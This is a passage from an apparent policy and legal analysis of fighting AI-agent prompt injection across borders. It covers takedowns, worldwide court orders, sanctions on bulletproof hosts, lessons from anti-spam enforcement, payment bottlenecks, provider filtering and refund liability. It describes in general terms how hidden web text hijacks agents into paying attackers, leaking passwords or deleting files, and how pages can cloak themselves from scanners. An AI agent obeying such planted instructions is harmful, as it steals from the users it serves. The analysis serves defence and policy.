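Complaints may matter less than these figures suggest. *INFERMAL* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars and left others unreported. The reported domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average and the unreported ones for 61. This is probably because registrars already subscribe to lists of phishing sites, or because other people were reporting the same domains.

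That system doesn't cover planted instructions. Banks and well-known brands pay companies to look for copies of their login pages, but a page of invented supplier reviews isn't a copy of anyone's site. These takedown times are also all measured from when someone notices or reports the site. Suppose one agent a day pays $5,000 to the page in B. The page would collect about $11,000 if it stayed up for 54 hours after detection, but it would already have collected $300,000 if it had gone unnoticed for two months. Finding such pages sooner would save far more money than removing them faster.

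Once the pages are known, a few registrars could make a large difference. Ten registrars handle 59.2 percent of the attack domains whose registrar is known, according to *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026). Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* found that five registrars accounted for half of the blocklisted domains created in 2025 under generic endings such as .com.

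### Orders with worldwide effect

A court in D may have no power over the hosting provider in B but considerable power over a search company or platform that does business in D. Whether it can make that company remove content worldwide is disputed.

In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the technology company Equustek was trying to stop a former distributor, Datalink, from selling a product based on Equustek's trade secrets. Datalink ignored court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling from an unknown location, so the Canadian courts ordered Google, which had done nothing wrong, to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. Conflict of Laws' *Worldwide Removal Order Upheld Against Google* explains that the Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two. The court reasoned that removing the sites only from the Canadian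 version of Google would not prevent the harm, since buyers were everywhere. Law Times' *Injunction with worldwide effect* adds that Google could still ask for a change to the order.

Google went instead to a federal court in California, which ruled later in 2017 that Section 230 made the order unenforceable in the United States. Google then asked the court in British Columbia to lift the order. The Canadian court refused in 2018 because the American ruling did not show that complying would force Google to break American law, so the order stayed in force in Canada.

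The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* in 2019. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, wanted Facebook to remove a post that called her a "corrupt oaf". The court held that EU law on intermediaries did not prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide, as long as the order respected international law. A court could also make Facebook remove identical copies, and versions similar enough for software to find without a fresh legal assessment.

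That second part of the ruling could help against planted instructions, because people mostly reuse the same few templates. An order against one page on a platform could cover many near-copies. But jokes and defensive notices use these templates too, so an order would have to specify the payment link or account number as well as the wording.

Worldwide removal is easier to justify for a page used to steal money than for an insult, because nearly every country punishes fraud. It is much harder to justify for an instruction such as "always recommend this shop". If only country D forbids such instructions, a worldwide order would impose D's advertising law on everyone else.

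The United States can often get a worldwide effect more simply, because the registries for .com, .org and .dev are American. Most of the affected pages in Unit 42's count had one of these endings. In 2012 American authorities took over the gambling site Bodog's .com address through Verisign, although the company had bought the name from a Canadian registrar. In the worked case, an American court could likewise cut off a .com name without help from B or C.

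### Seizures won by companies

Private companies can use the same route. Microsoft has done so since 2010, when it obtained a court order against 277 domains used to control the Waledac botnet. It typically sues unnamed defendants and asks an American judge for an urgent order without notifying them, so that they can't react before it takes effect. The order requires the registries to redirect the domains to servers that Microsoft controls, which can be done without identifying or arresting the attacker.

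In September 2025, Microsoft used a court order to seize 338 websites belonging to RaccoonO365, a service that sold phishing kits and had helped steal passwords in 94 countries. In January 2026, it brought cases in the United States and Britain against RedVDS, which rented cheap virtual computers to fraudsters.

The effects of a takedown don't always last. In May 2025, Microsoft seized about 2,300 domains from the operators of Lumma, a program that steals passwords, and the US Justice Department seized its control panel. The security company Trend Micro reported that by July, Lumma attacks had returned to about their usual level.

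An agent provider could bring a case like this against a campaign that hijacked many of its customers' agents. Its legal claims might be weaker than Microsoft's, which usually rely on malware, break-ins and misuse of its trademarks. A page of plain text that never mentions the provider doesn't use its trademarks, and it is unclear whether the attacker gained "access" to a computer under American hacking law. If a single page caused a $5,000 loss, the legal fees would exceed that amount.

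### Bulletproof hosting and sanctions

Bulletproof hosting companies promise customers that they will ignore complaints and police requests. They charge more for this, and often rent their machines through resellers or move between countries. If the attacker has chosen such a company in B, notices under the Digital Services Act will achieve nothing, and only a local court with willing police could force it to act. The registrar in C can still suspend the domain name, and larger networks can refuse to carry the company's traffic, as they did with the American hosting provider McColo in 2008.

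Governments have begun to sanction these companies, which freezes their assets and makes it illegal for suppliers to do business with them. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian provider used by the ransomware group LockBit. Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline the same week. Because the servers were in a country willing to seize them, taking them offline did more immediate damage than a sanction alone could have.

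Others adapted quickly. The EU sanctioned Stark Industries in May 2025, but the security company Recorded Future found that Stark had started moving its network beforehand and then carried on under a new name through a Dutch company. The United States sanctioned the Russian provider Aeza in July 2025. Aeza soon began moving its internet addresses to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, which the United States sanctioned in November.

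In May 2025, the United States also sanctioned FUNNULL, a company in the Philippines, for supplying websites to investment scams that had cost Americans more than $200 million. A year later, Rose and Aaron (2026) wrote to ICANN about gangs that had registered huge numbers of domains, including FUNNULL, and called efforts to stop such registrations "partial and far from effective". At one registrar, 88 percent of new domains had ended up on blocklists.

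Sanctions make these businesses more expensive to run, since each move takes work and may lose customers. But sanctions are too slow to help take down a particular page, which the attacker can copy to another server in minutes.

### Removing the wrong pages

Most people who plant instructions aren't thieves, so a provider that deleted every page with a suspicious phrase would mainly punish pranksters and site owners protecting their text. It would also remove tutorials that teach programmers how to stop the attack.

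Security researchers have already had this problem with ordinary hacking tools. In March 2021, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a researcher's code demonstrating an attack on Microsoft's email servers, which the Hafnium group was exploiting at the time. Other researchers complained that defenders needed such code. GitHub then changed its rules to expressly allow security research, but kept the power to restrict code that criminals are using in a current attack. A similar rule would suit prompt injection. It would allow a working example in a research repository but require the removal of a fake software library that sends agents to a payment page.

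Mistakes do more harm when a registrar makes them, because the whole site disappears. *DNS abuse discussions at ICANN81* (2024), from CENTR, which represents the registries of country-code domains, reports that earlier debates about abuse had largely overlooked risks to domain owners' human rights. The registrar NiceNIC restored 350 (4.29 percent) of the 8,160 domains it suspended in April 2026. This figure is not an error rate, because some of those owners may have removed a hacker's page first, and others with a good case may never have appealed.

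An author whose page is removed has different remedies depending on where the provider is. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting provider must generally give reasons for a removal. Larger platforms must also offer a free internal complaint procedure and stop processing reports from people who repeatedly send plainly baseless ones. In the United States, Section 230 protects a provider that removed the page in good faith, even if it mistook a joke for an attack.

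A reviewer can avoid many mistakes by checking what the text tells the agent to do. If a hidden line tells the agent to send money to the line's author, hand over a password or delete files, the provider has good reason to remove it at once. If the line tells the agent to write a poem about corn, the provider can write to the site's owner first.

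## What did the fight against spam show about enforcement across borders?

Spam laws have punished some senders, but rarely those who hide abroad. According to the security company Kaspersky, about 47 percent of the world's email was still spam in 2024, but most people see little of it because a few large mailbox providers filter it out. Shutting down spammers' servers reduced spam only briefly, while closing the accounts that received customers' payments hurt some spammers badly. Filtering and payment controls could both help against pages that hijack AI agents, but payment controls can't stop an attacker who wants data or only wants to do damage.

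Like attacks on AI agents, spam is cheap to send from anywhere and crosses borders easily, its senders hide, and each victim loses little. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced one Viagra advertisement from 2010 in *Click Trajectories* (2011). A network of hijacked computers delivered the email. The link used a domain name from a Russian registrar, a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was at a Turkish address, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills came from Chennai in India. This involved six countries, not counting the buyer's, compared with five in the whole worked case.

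### The American and Canadian spam laws

The CAN-SPAM Act, which Congress passed in 2003, allows unsolicited advertising by email but requires senders to identify themselves truthfully, give a postal address, avoid deceptive subject lines and stop writing to people who opt out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each email. States and internet providers can also sue, but ordinary recipients can't. Sending bulk email through hijacked computers or with forged sender details can be a crime.

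Congress also asked the FTC to consider a "do not email" list like the one for telephone calls. The agency advised against it in 2004, because spammers could use the list to find working addresses and nobody could reliably tell who had sent an email.

The FTC's largest penalty under the Act is $2.95 million, from the security camera company Verkada in 2024. Verkada had sent prospective customers millions of emails, many without a working way to opt out. It was an American company with a known address and the money to pay. Private lawsuits have produced far larger sums on paper. In 2008 a California court ordered Adam Guerbuez, a Canadian, to pay Facebook $873 million for sending spam to its users. A Quebec court agreed to enforce the judgment, but by then he had filed for bankruptcy.

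Agencies in several countries cooperated against HerbalKing, a group that advertised pills. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus once blamed it for up to a third of all spam. One of its leaders, Lance Atkinson, was a New Zealander living in Australia. The FTC had already won a $2.2 million judgment against him and a partner in 2005 for an earlier spam business, but that hadn't stopped him. In 2008 the FTC persuaded a court in Chicago to freeze the group's American assets, and a year later it won a further $15.15 million judgment. New Zealand fined him NZ$100,000, and Australia fined him A$210,000. The case shows that three countries can act against the same spammer without an extradition.

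Criminal cases against foreign spammers have depended on the defendants travelling abroad, as did several of the extraditions in recent hacking cases. Spanish police arrested Peter Levashov, the Russian who ran the Kelihos spam network, while he was on holiday in Barcelona in 2017. He pleaded guilty in the United States, and in 2021 a judge sentenced him to the 33 months he had already served.

Canada's anti-spam law, which took effect in 2014, is stricter. A business generally needs the recipient's consent before it sends a commercial message, and the maximum penalty is C$10 million per violation. The law applies if a computer in Canada is used to send or open the message, so it covers a sender in Russia who writes to someone in Toronto. Actual penalties have been much smaller. In the first major case, the regulator fined a Quebec training company, Compu-Finder, C$1.1 million in 2015, then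 cut the fine to C$200,000 after a review.

There is some evidence that the Canadian law had an effect at home. The email filtering company Cloudmark reported in 2015 that spam sent from Canada had fallen by 37 percent. But it also found that Canadians were receiving 29 percent less email of all kinds. This suggests that law-abiding companies had become more cautious, though criminals in other countries had no such reason to stop.

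Neither law fits the worked case well, because the case involves a web page rather than an email, and an order to pay rather than an advertisement. The rules that helped agencies cooperate are more useful.

### Cooperation between consumer agencies

The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 made it easier for the FTC to work with foreign agencies. The FTC had asked Congress for the law in *The US SAFE WEB Act* (2005). The Act confirms that the FTC can pursue foreign conduct that causes reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States. It also lets the FTC share confidential files with foreign agencies and, on their behalf, demand documents from American companies.

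The FTC (2023) reported to Congress that it had shared such information 175 times, with 43 agencies in 20 countries. It had also issued more than 140 demands on behalf of foreign agencies and brought at least 145 cases with a cross-border element. These figures cover all kinds of fraud and deception, not just spam. Over roughly the same period, Americans reported 1.14 million cross-border frauds and losses of more than $4.4 billion. That is about one case for every 7,900 reports, although a single case can cover thousands of victims.

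In the worked case, the power to demand documents may be the most useful part of the Act. Suppose E is the United States and a consumer agency in D is investigating the page. The Act would let the FTC order the agent provider to hand over business records, even if the conduct were legal in the United States. This avoids the dual criminality problem and may be faster than mutual legal assistance. But the FTC is a civil agency that can't arrest anyone or obtain search warrants, and the usual American limits on disclosing the contents of accounts would still apply.

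The Act expires on September 30, 2027, unless Congress renews it, and the FTC has asked Congress to make it permanent. The FTC has also asked for help with a 2021 Supreme Court decision that, according to the agency, severely limited its ability to get money back for victims.

The agencies' international network began in October 2004, when 15 countries joined the London Action Plan, according to Virus Bulletin's *Action plan on spam* (2004). Members promised to name a contact person and hold regular calls about cases and investigative techniques, but they took on no duty to act on each other's requests. The network became the Unsolicited Communications Enforcement Network, or UCENet, on September 9, 2016, according to a UCENet memorandum (2017). By then, eleven authorities, including regulators from Britain, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, had signed an agreement on sharing intelligence,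 described in WiredGov's *Worldwide fight to tackle nuisance messages intensifies*.

Such a network costs little and can connect small complaints. If thirty consumer agencies each had one report of the page in B, a shared list of payment links would show that they all had the same page. But the network can't help much if the attacker's country doesn't join. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the FTC's latest report on ransomware and other cyberattacks described "little or no direct enforcement cooperation" with Russia or China on such attacks. At a conference in 2024, Chinese officials proposed talks on a voluntary agreement, but nothing followed.

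### The disconnection of McColo

McColo was a hosting company in California whose customers included the people controlling several of the largest botnets used for sending spam. Complaints to the company had achieved nothing. On November 11, 2008, its two main internet providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, cut it off without a court order after a Washington Post reporter showed them evidence of what it hosted. The infected computers kept running but no longer received instructions.

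| Time | Source of the measurement | Spam volume |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | IronPort | 190 billion messages a day |
| November 11 | IronPort | 112 billion, a fall of 41 percent |
| November 12 | Spamhaus | About 60 percent below the earlier level |
| November 25 | MessageLabs | Twice the level of a week before |
| Early December | IronPort | Less than half the earlier level |
| Early December | MessageLabs | About two-thirds of the earlier level |
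| Late March 2009 | Google | Back to the earlier level |

The first IronPort figures come from Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered*. The 41 percent fall is probably too low, because McColo was online until early afternoon that day. Spamhaus noted that reported falls ranged from 5 to 90 percent, and thought the lowest figures came from companies that counted spam only after their blocklists had removed most of it.

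Clayton (2009) examined this more closely in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, using seven weeks of records from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell sharply there too, but blocklists caught a smaller share of what remained, presumably because the lists had worked well against the infected computers that had just stopped sending. Before the shutdown, the provider could reject as many as 900,000 emails a day because the recipients didn't exist. Afterwards, it rejected about 50,000. A customer whose provider relied on these simple checks would have noticed less improvement than the headlines suggested.

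The spammers soon recovered, and the benefit of the shutdown lasted about four months. McColo came back online through another provider for a few hours on the weekend of November 15, and its botnets started sending again. Two of them, Rustock and Srizbi, were running again by the end of the month, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008). Prince (2008) reported the doubling at MessageLabs in *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown*, and Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) gives the Google figure.

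Dropping a customer was a small step for two companies, and it still reduced spam for four months. But an attacker who plants instructions would lose much less from a similar shutdown. The botnet owners had to regain control of hundreds of thousands of machines, while the attacker in A only has to copy one page to another server. Disconnecting any single host would also leave most injected content online, since the content that Khodayari and colleagues found was spread over about 2,000 sites.

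### Three banks behind most of the spam

Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know which part of the spam business would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010 and used software to visit the sites. They sorted the sites by what they sold, concentrating on medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Most shops belonged to one of a few dozen "affiliate programs", which ran the shops and paid spammers a commission for each customer.

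The researchers also placed more than 100 orders with specially issued Visa cards. The card issuer gave them the payment records, which identified each shop's bank. The 76 purchases with complete records went through only 13 banks. Three of those banks handled payments for the programs advertised in more than 95 percent of the spam. This estimate assumes that every shop in a program used the same bank, which the test purchases largely supported.

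Other parts of the business were also concentrated. One Russian registrar had supplied almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. But a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for less than a dollar, and hosting that ignored complaints cost as little as $30 a month. A new bank account for card payments, however, took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accepted such customers. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, they found only one new bank.

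Levchenko and colleagues therefore suggested that American customers' banks refuse card payments to the few banks that served spammers, much as they already refused some payments to gambling sites. This wouldn't require cooperation from governments in the countries where the shops' banks were based, where selling the goods might be legal. The Visa and Mastercard networks handled nearly all the money.

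### What happened when sellers lost their accounts

Companies whose products the shops had copied soon tried something similar. They bought goods from the shops, identified the receiving accounts and complained to the card networks, which could fine the banks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues measured the results in *Priceless* (2012). They attempted 676 orders from 40 affiliate programs over about two years, and 429 succeeded. Whenever an account stopped appearing in their records, they checked what happened to the program's next order.

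| Next order | 185 accounts without a complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

So complaints mostly made programs change banks, and programs that drew complaints were hardly more likely to stop selling than the rest. The results differed widely by product. After complaints, 6 of 16 software accounts had no successor, compared with 4 of 32 pharmacy accounts. These numbers are so small that a few accounts either way would change the percentages considerably.

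The software campaign worked better because one manufacturer went after every program and complained again each time a program found a new bank. In late November 2011, a program called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. One participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's term for pirated software). Pharmacies had more money, and the complaints against them were less systematic. Even so, each change of bank was expensive. Banks commonly held back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

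Sellers also adapted in ways that drove away customers. Some pharmacies began telephoning buyers or demanding photo identification to keep out investigators, and one spammer reported that only about 10 percent of orders went through. Others labelled their sales as cosmetics or groceries to hide them from the card networks. By the time of McCoy's later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, criminal payment processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers.

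Cryptocurrency weakened the bottleneck further. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) studied 4.3 million emails whose senders threatened to publish sexual videos of the recipients unless they paid in Bitcoin. These spammers needed no shop, goods or willing bank. They received at least $1.3 million in 11 months, or about 30 cents per email in the sample. Pharmacies and software sellers had tried Bitcoin in 2012 with little success, since a customer who wants cheap pills can buy them elsewhere with a card, an option that a blackmail victim doesn't have.

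### Blocklists and sender authentication

Most of the daily work against spam happens at the receiving end. A blocklist is a published list of internet addresses or domains that have sent spam. The receiving server checks the sender against the list and can refuse the connection before reading the message. This requires no proof of a crime and works whatever country the sender is in.

An American marketing company, e360, sued Spamhaus, then based in Britain, for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus stopped defending itself because it thought American courts had no authority over it, and in 2006 a judge in Chicago awarded e360 $11.7 million. After several appeals, the award fell to $3 in 2011. The difficulty of enforcing judgments across borders had protected the organisation fighting spam.

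The original design of email let anyone write any sender's name, and blocklists work poorly when spammers can pretend to be someone else. Three standards now address this. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver checks against a key published by the domain. DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches the one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

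Few senders had a strong reason to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC until Google and Yahoo required them. Since February 2024, anyone sending more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to use all three and offer a one-click way to unsubscribe from marketing mail. Google also tells senders to keep user spam reports below 0.3 percent of messages. Google said that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024 than the year before. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer mailboxes in 2025. A few companies changed how businesses worldwide send email, which the London Action Plan had not done in twenty years.

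Legitimate companies that fixed their settings account for part of the 265 billion figure, so it doesn't measure how much spam disappeared. Authentication shows which domain sent a message, not whether the sender is honest. A spammer can buy a domain for a few dollars and set up all three standards correctly.

### The costs for small senders

Large companies have staff to manage this, but a village choir or a one-person shop may not. Google's strictest rules don't apply to a sender with 200 subscribers, but even small senders need SPF or DKIM. If Google applied its complaint limit literally to such a list, one complaint would exceed it, since one in 200 is 0.5 percent. Many small businesses used to send newsletters from a free Gmail address through a mailing service. Those newsletters now tend to fail the checks, so the businesses need their own domain and someone who can configure it.

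Stricter rules have also broken lawful uses of email that the rules' designers knew about. In April 2014 Yahoo asked other providers to reject any mail from a yahoo.com address that failed DMARC. Traditional mailing lists forward a member's message through their own server and often change the subject line, so list messages from Yahoo users failed the test. Other providers rejected these messages, and some lists then removed innocent subscribers because mail to them kept bouncing.

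Blocklists can also block legitimate mail. A small company on a rented server may share an internet address with hundreds of other customers, and one spammer among them can get everyone's mail refused. Spamhaus also publishes a list of addresses, such as home broadband connections, that it thinks should not send mail directly. This stops spam from many infected home computers, but it also stops mail from people who run their own servers at home. Many of them have moved to large providers, which makes those providers even more powerful.

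### What would work against hijacked agents

The payment records are the strongest reason for optimism about thefts like the one in the worked case. The attacker needs somewhere to receive the $5,000, and the known payment links led to PayPal or Stripe. An investigator can identify the account without buying anything, because the link is in the text of the page. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) argues that fraudsters in general can multiply fake accounts and other means of attack more easily than ways to cash out. As a result, many attacks share the same few ways to cash out.

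Most people who bought pills from spam wanted them and received them, so they had little reason to complain to their bank. By contrast, someone whose agent has paid a thief $5,000 will dispute the payment, and a run of disputes can quickly get the thief's account closed. But the thief may need an account for only a few days, whereas a pharmacy needed reliable payments for years. A money mule's account could be enough, and cryptocurrency avoids the bank altogether, as in the Grok theft.

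Payment companies that handle such money may face legal action. In 2025 the payment processor Paddle agreed to pay $5 million to settle claims that it had processed payments for deceptive tech-support sellers, and Walmart agreed to a $10 million judgment over fraudulent money transfers, according to the FTC (2026). A regulator in D that can't reach the attacker may therefore be able to act against a company that handled the money.

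None of this helps if the page makes the agent reveal a password or delete files. The attacker can collect stolen data on any server and may never sell it, and an attacker who only wants to destroy things receives no payment to trace. Few of the planted instructions found so far ask for money, so the payment bottleneck is useful against a rare but costly kind of attack.

Filtering applies more widely because it doesn't depend on the attacker's motive. A few agent providers read web pages for millions of users, much as Google and Yahoo receive email for millions. If a provider finds that a page has hijacked one agent, it can block the page for all its customers in every country the same day. It could also notice that agents in thirty countries had encountered the same payment link, a pattern no single country's police could see. Providers could share these findings, as mail companies share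 blocklists.

AI providers would have more trouble than mail companies learning which pages are hostile. Gmail users press a button to report spam, but a user whose agent reads a hidden instruction never sees it, so can't report it. Providers could instead count how often users refuse when an agent asks them to confirm a payment to a new recipient. A site can also show one version of a page to a provider's scanner and another to the provider's agents. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no provider monitoring its agents, so it would need to subscribe to a list of hostile pages.

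Such filters could hurt small websites as spam filters hurt small senders of email. A strict filter might block any page with hidden text addressed to AI systems, including pages whose owners only want to prevent copying. If more people shop through agents, a small shop whose page is blocked could lose many customers without knowing why. Providers would need to tell site owners about blocks and let them appeal, which would take staff and also give thieves a little information. Authentication would help less than it did with email, because a hostile page already has a domain name that anyone can look up, and proposals to give agents verified identities wouldn't show whether the page is honest.

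### Where the comparison fails

Spam works only if someone reads the message and decides to buy, and hardly anyone does. In 2008 Chris Kanich and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the one behind *Click Trajectories*, took over part of a botnet and replaced the spammers' shop with a harmless copy. Nearly 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases, about one for every 12 million. Spammers therefore had to send enormous numbers of messages, which landed in researchers' trap mailboxes and provided examples for improving filters.

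A planted instruction can succeed much more often than spam. In trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models obeyed planted instructions at least 0.2 percent of the time, even when the page's structure was left intact. Those instructions were mostly harmless and every page reached a model, while filters had stopped much of the spam, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But even if a payment instruction were a hundred times less likely to work, it would produce about one theft per 50,000 visits by agents. The attacker also doesn't have to send anything, so there may be no mass of copies for anyone to notice.

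An agent also acts faster than a person. A person may leave an email unread for hours, and by then a blocklist may include the link. The agent in the worked case can read the page and order the payment within seconds. A filter that learns about a page from its first victims can protect only later ones. Holding payments to new recipients for a few hours would restore some of the delay that human readers gave spam filters, but it would also slow the agent's honest purchases.

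## Who bears the loss when the attacker is out of reach?

If nobody can recover the $5,000 from the attacker, an American user may well lose all of it, while a European consumer has a better claim to a refund from the bank. Both would first have to argue that they didn't authorise the payment their hijacked agent made, and no court or regulator appears to have settled that question. They could also claim against the agent provider, but American contracts often cap such claims at a small sum, and the EU's new product liability rules don't cover stolen money.

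### Refunds from the bank

| Account | Main rule | The user can get a refund if | The most the user then loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer's bank account | Regulation E | The transfer was unauthorised | $50 or $500 if the user reports it in time |
| US consumer's credit card | Regulation Z | The agent had no actual, implied or apparent authority | $50 |
| US business account | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The payment was unauthorised and the bank did not follow the agreed security procedure | Nothing |
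| EU consumer's account | Second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) | The user did not consent to the payment | €50, unless the user was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
| UK consumer's account | Payment Services Regulations 2017 | The user did not consent to the payment | £35, with the same exception |

Under Regulation E, the bank must prove that a transfer was authorised, as the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains. A consumer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. In the worked case, a consumer who reported promptly would recover at least $4,950 if the payment was unauthorised, and perhaps nothing if it was authorised.

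The definition of an unauthorized transfer, which Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* reproduces, covers a transfer that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. It excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official guidance, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who permits someone, such as a family member or co-worker, to make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission.

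Lawyers disagree about what this means for AI agents. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats the matter as largely settled in the banks' favour, because users who share their login details are responsible for the resulting payments, whether they shared them with a person or with software. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents the banks, is less certain and asks whether a compromised agent should be treated differently. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks have to refund. In November, the payments company Chargeflow looked for CFPB rules or guidance on agents and found none (*Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026*, 2026).

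Goodwin's view is more convincing for an agent that buys the wrong laptop than for one that a stranger has hijacked. The user in the worked case asked only for research on suppliers, whereas the CFPB's example concerns someone with permission to make at least some transfers. But the regulation's only test is whether the consumer furnished the access device. The user could reply that the agent never received a password and worked in a browser where the user was already logged in. That argument may fail, because the CFPB defines an access device to include any "other means of access" to the account.

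A better argument is that the attacker initiated the payment. The attacker is a person, had no authority, and received no access device from the user. Prosecutors could use similar reasoning to treat the agent's access as the attacker's. The bank would answer that the attacker never contacted it and never obtained any means of accessing the account. A court could accept either argument.

Several large banks have tried to put the loss on customers through their terms. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there. In November, Citi changed its terms so that whatever an agent does with a customer's access counts as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that JPMorgan,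 Bank of America, PNC and Citizens had also changed their terms, and that Wells Fargo's new terms would take effect on November 24. California is now examining whether banks are shifting these losses unfairly (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

The new terms may matter less than they seem to. The statute behind Regulation E doesn't let consumers sign away their rights under it, so a bank can't use its terms to refuse a refund for an unauthorised payment. Customers would have borne the loss from an authorised payment even without the new terms. The terms could still discourage people from making a claim.

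None of this protects a business account, which someone researching suppliers may well be using. Goodwin explains that even an unauthorised payment order binds a business customer if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. An order from the customer's own logged-in session would often pass that test.

### Consent in the EU and Britain

PSD2 treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Otherwise the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. A record that someone entered the right codes does not by itself prove consent. Businesses can agree to weaker protection.

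The result will often depend on the extra check that EU law requires for online payments. The payer must usually confirm with two separate factors, such as a password and a phone, and the confirmation must be tied to the amount and the recipient. The exemptions for small payments and trusted recipients would not cover $5,000 to a stranger. If the user approved the transfer on a phone because the agent had described the attacker as a genuine supplier, the bank would say that the user consented. If the agent completed the check itself by reading the user's text messages, the bank might allege gross negligence, which, if proven, would leave the user with the whole loss. If the bank skipped the check, the user should get everything back unless the user acted fraudulently. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (March 2026) still listed authorisation, authentication and liability as open questions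 in Europe.

EU negotiators provisionally agreed on replacement rules in November 2025, according to DLA Piper's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026). Payment companies without robust fraud prevention would have to cover customers' losses in full, and all payment companies would have to check that a recipient's name matches the account number (RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*). The name check would offer little protection if the planted instructions gave the account holder's real name.

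The deal could also shift part of the loss to a platform. TechRepublic's *EU Reaches Landmark Deal to Curb Online Payment Fraud* reports that a platform that leaves up fraudulent content after a complaint may have to reimburse the payment company that compensated the victim. This might cover a shopping site with a hostile review, but probably not the hosting provider in B, which only rents out a server. Under current law, the user in D has little chance of holding that provider liable unless it ignored a clear complaint, and in the United States perhaps not even then.

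Britain has two routes to a refund, and neither is well suited to payments made by a hijacked agent. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* gives the example of a small business that lets an agent pay invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with new bank details in hidden text, and the agent pays. The first route covers payments the customer did not authorise. The bank can argue that the owner consented in advance to the agent's payments, though consent to pay an invoice need not extend to following a stranger's instructions hidden in it. The second route is a reimbursement scheme for people tricked into making transfers, but its definition requires the fraudster to have manipulated, deceived or persuaded "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software. The scheme also covers only payments between British accounts, so it would not help a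 British victim whose money went straight to an account abroad.

In July, HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) asked whether Britain's rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for payments by agents. The consultation closed on October 6, and by mid-November the Treasury had not published a response, according to Chargeflow. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons points out that any rule would first require establishing whether the agent exceeded the authority its user gave it.

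### Contract and negligence claims against the provider

A user whose bank refuses to pay could turn to the company that built the agent, but the contract is usually the first obstacle. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $5,000. Anthropic's consumer terms have used six months instead of 12, which would give $120. These caps don't depend on whether an injection caused the loss.

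European consumers have more protection from such terms. EU law lets courts disregard unfair terms in consumer contracts, and in Britain a company can't exclude its duty to provide a service with reasonable care. In the United States, many online companies also require arbitration and forbid class actions. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium therefore doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims against agent providers.

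A negligence claim raises a different problem, because the user has lost money without injury or property damage. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely economic losses, and English courts generally allow them only if the defendant assumed responsibility for the claimant's finances. German tort law doesn't protect a person's wealth as such, so a German user would probably rely on the contract.

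If a court allowed the claim, the user would have to show that the provider had been careless. The risk of prompt injection is well known, so the provider would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. But a successful attack doesn't prove carelessness, since even a well-designed agent may fail. The user's strongest argument would be that the provider let an agent with a research task send $5,000 to a new recipient without asking the user first.

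### The Guess case

The FTC brought an early case of this kind against the clothing company Guess, which had promised on its website to keep customers' data encrypted at all times. In February 2002, a visitor used SQL injection to read customers' credit card numbers in plain text. The FTC alleged that the site had been vulnerable to commonly known attacks since at least October 2000, and that Guess had not taken reasonable steps to find and prevent them. Guess settled in 2003 without paying a fine, but agreed to set up a security programme and have an outside expert assess it every two years.

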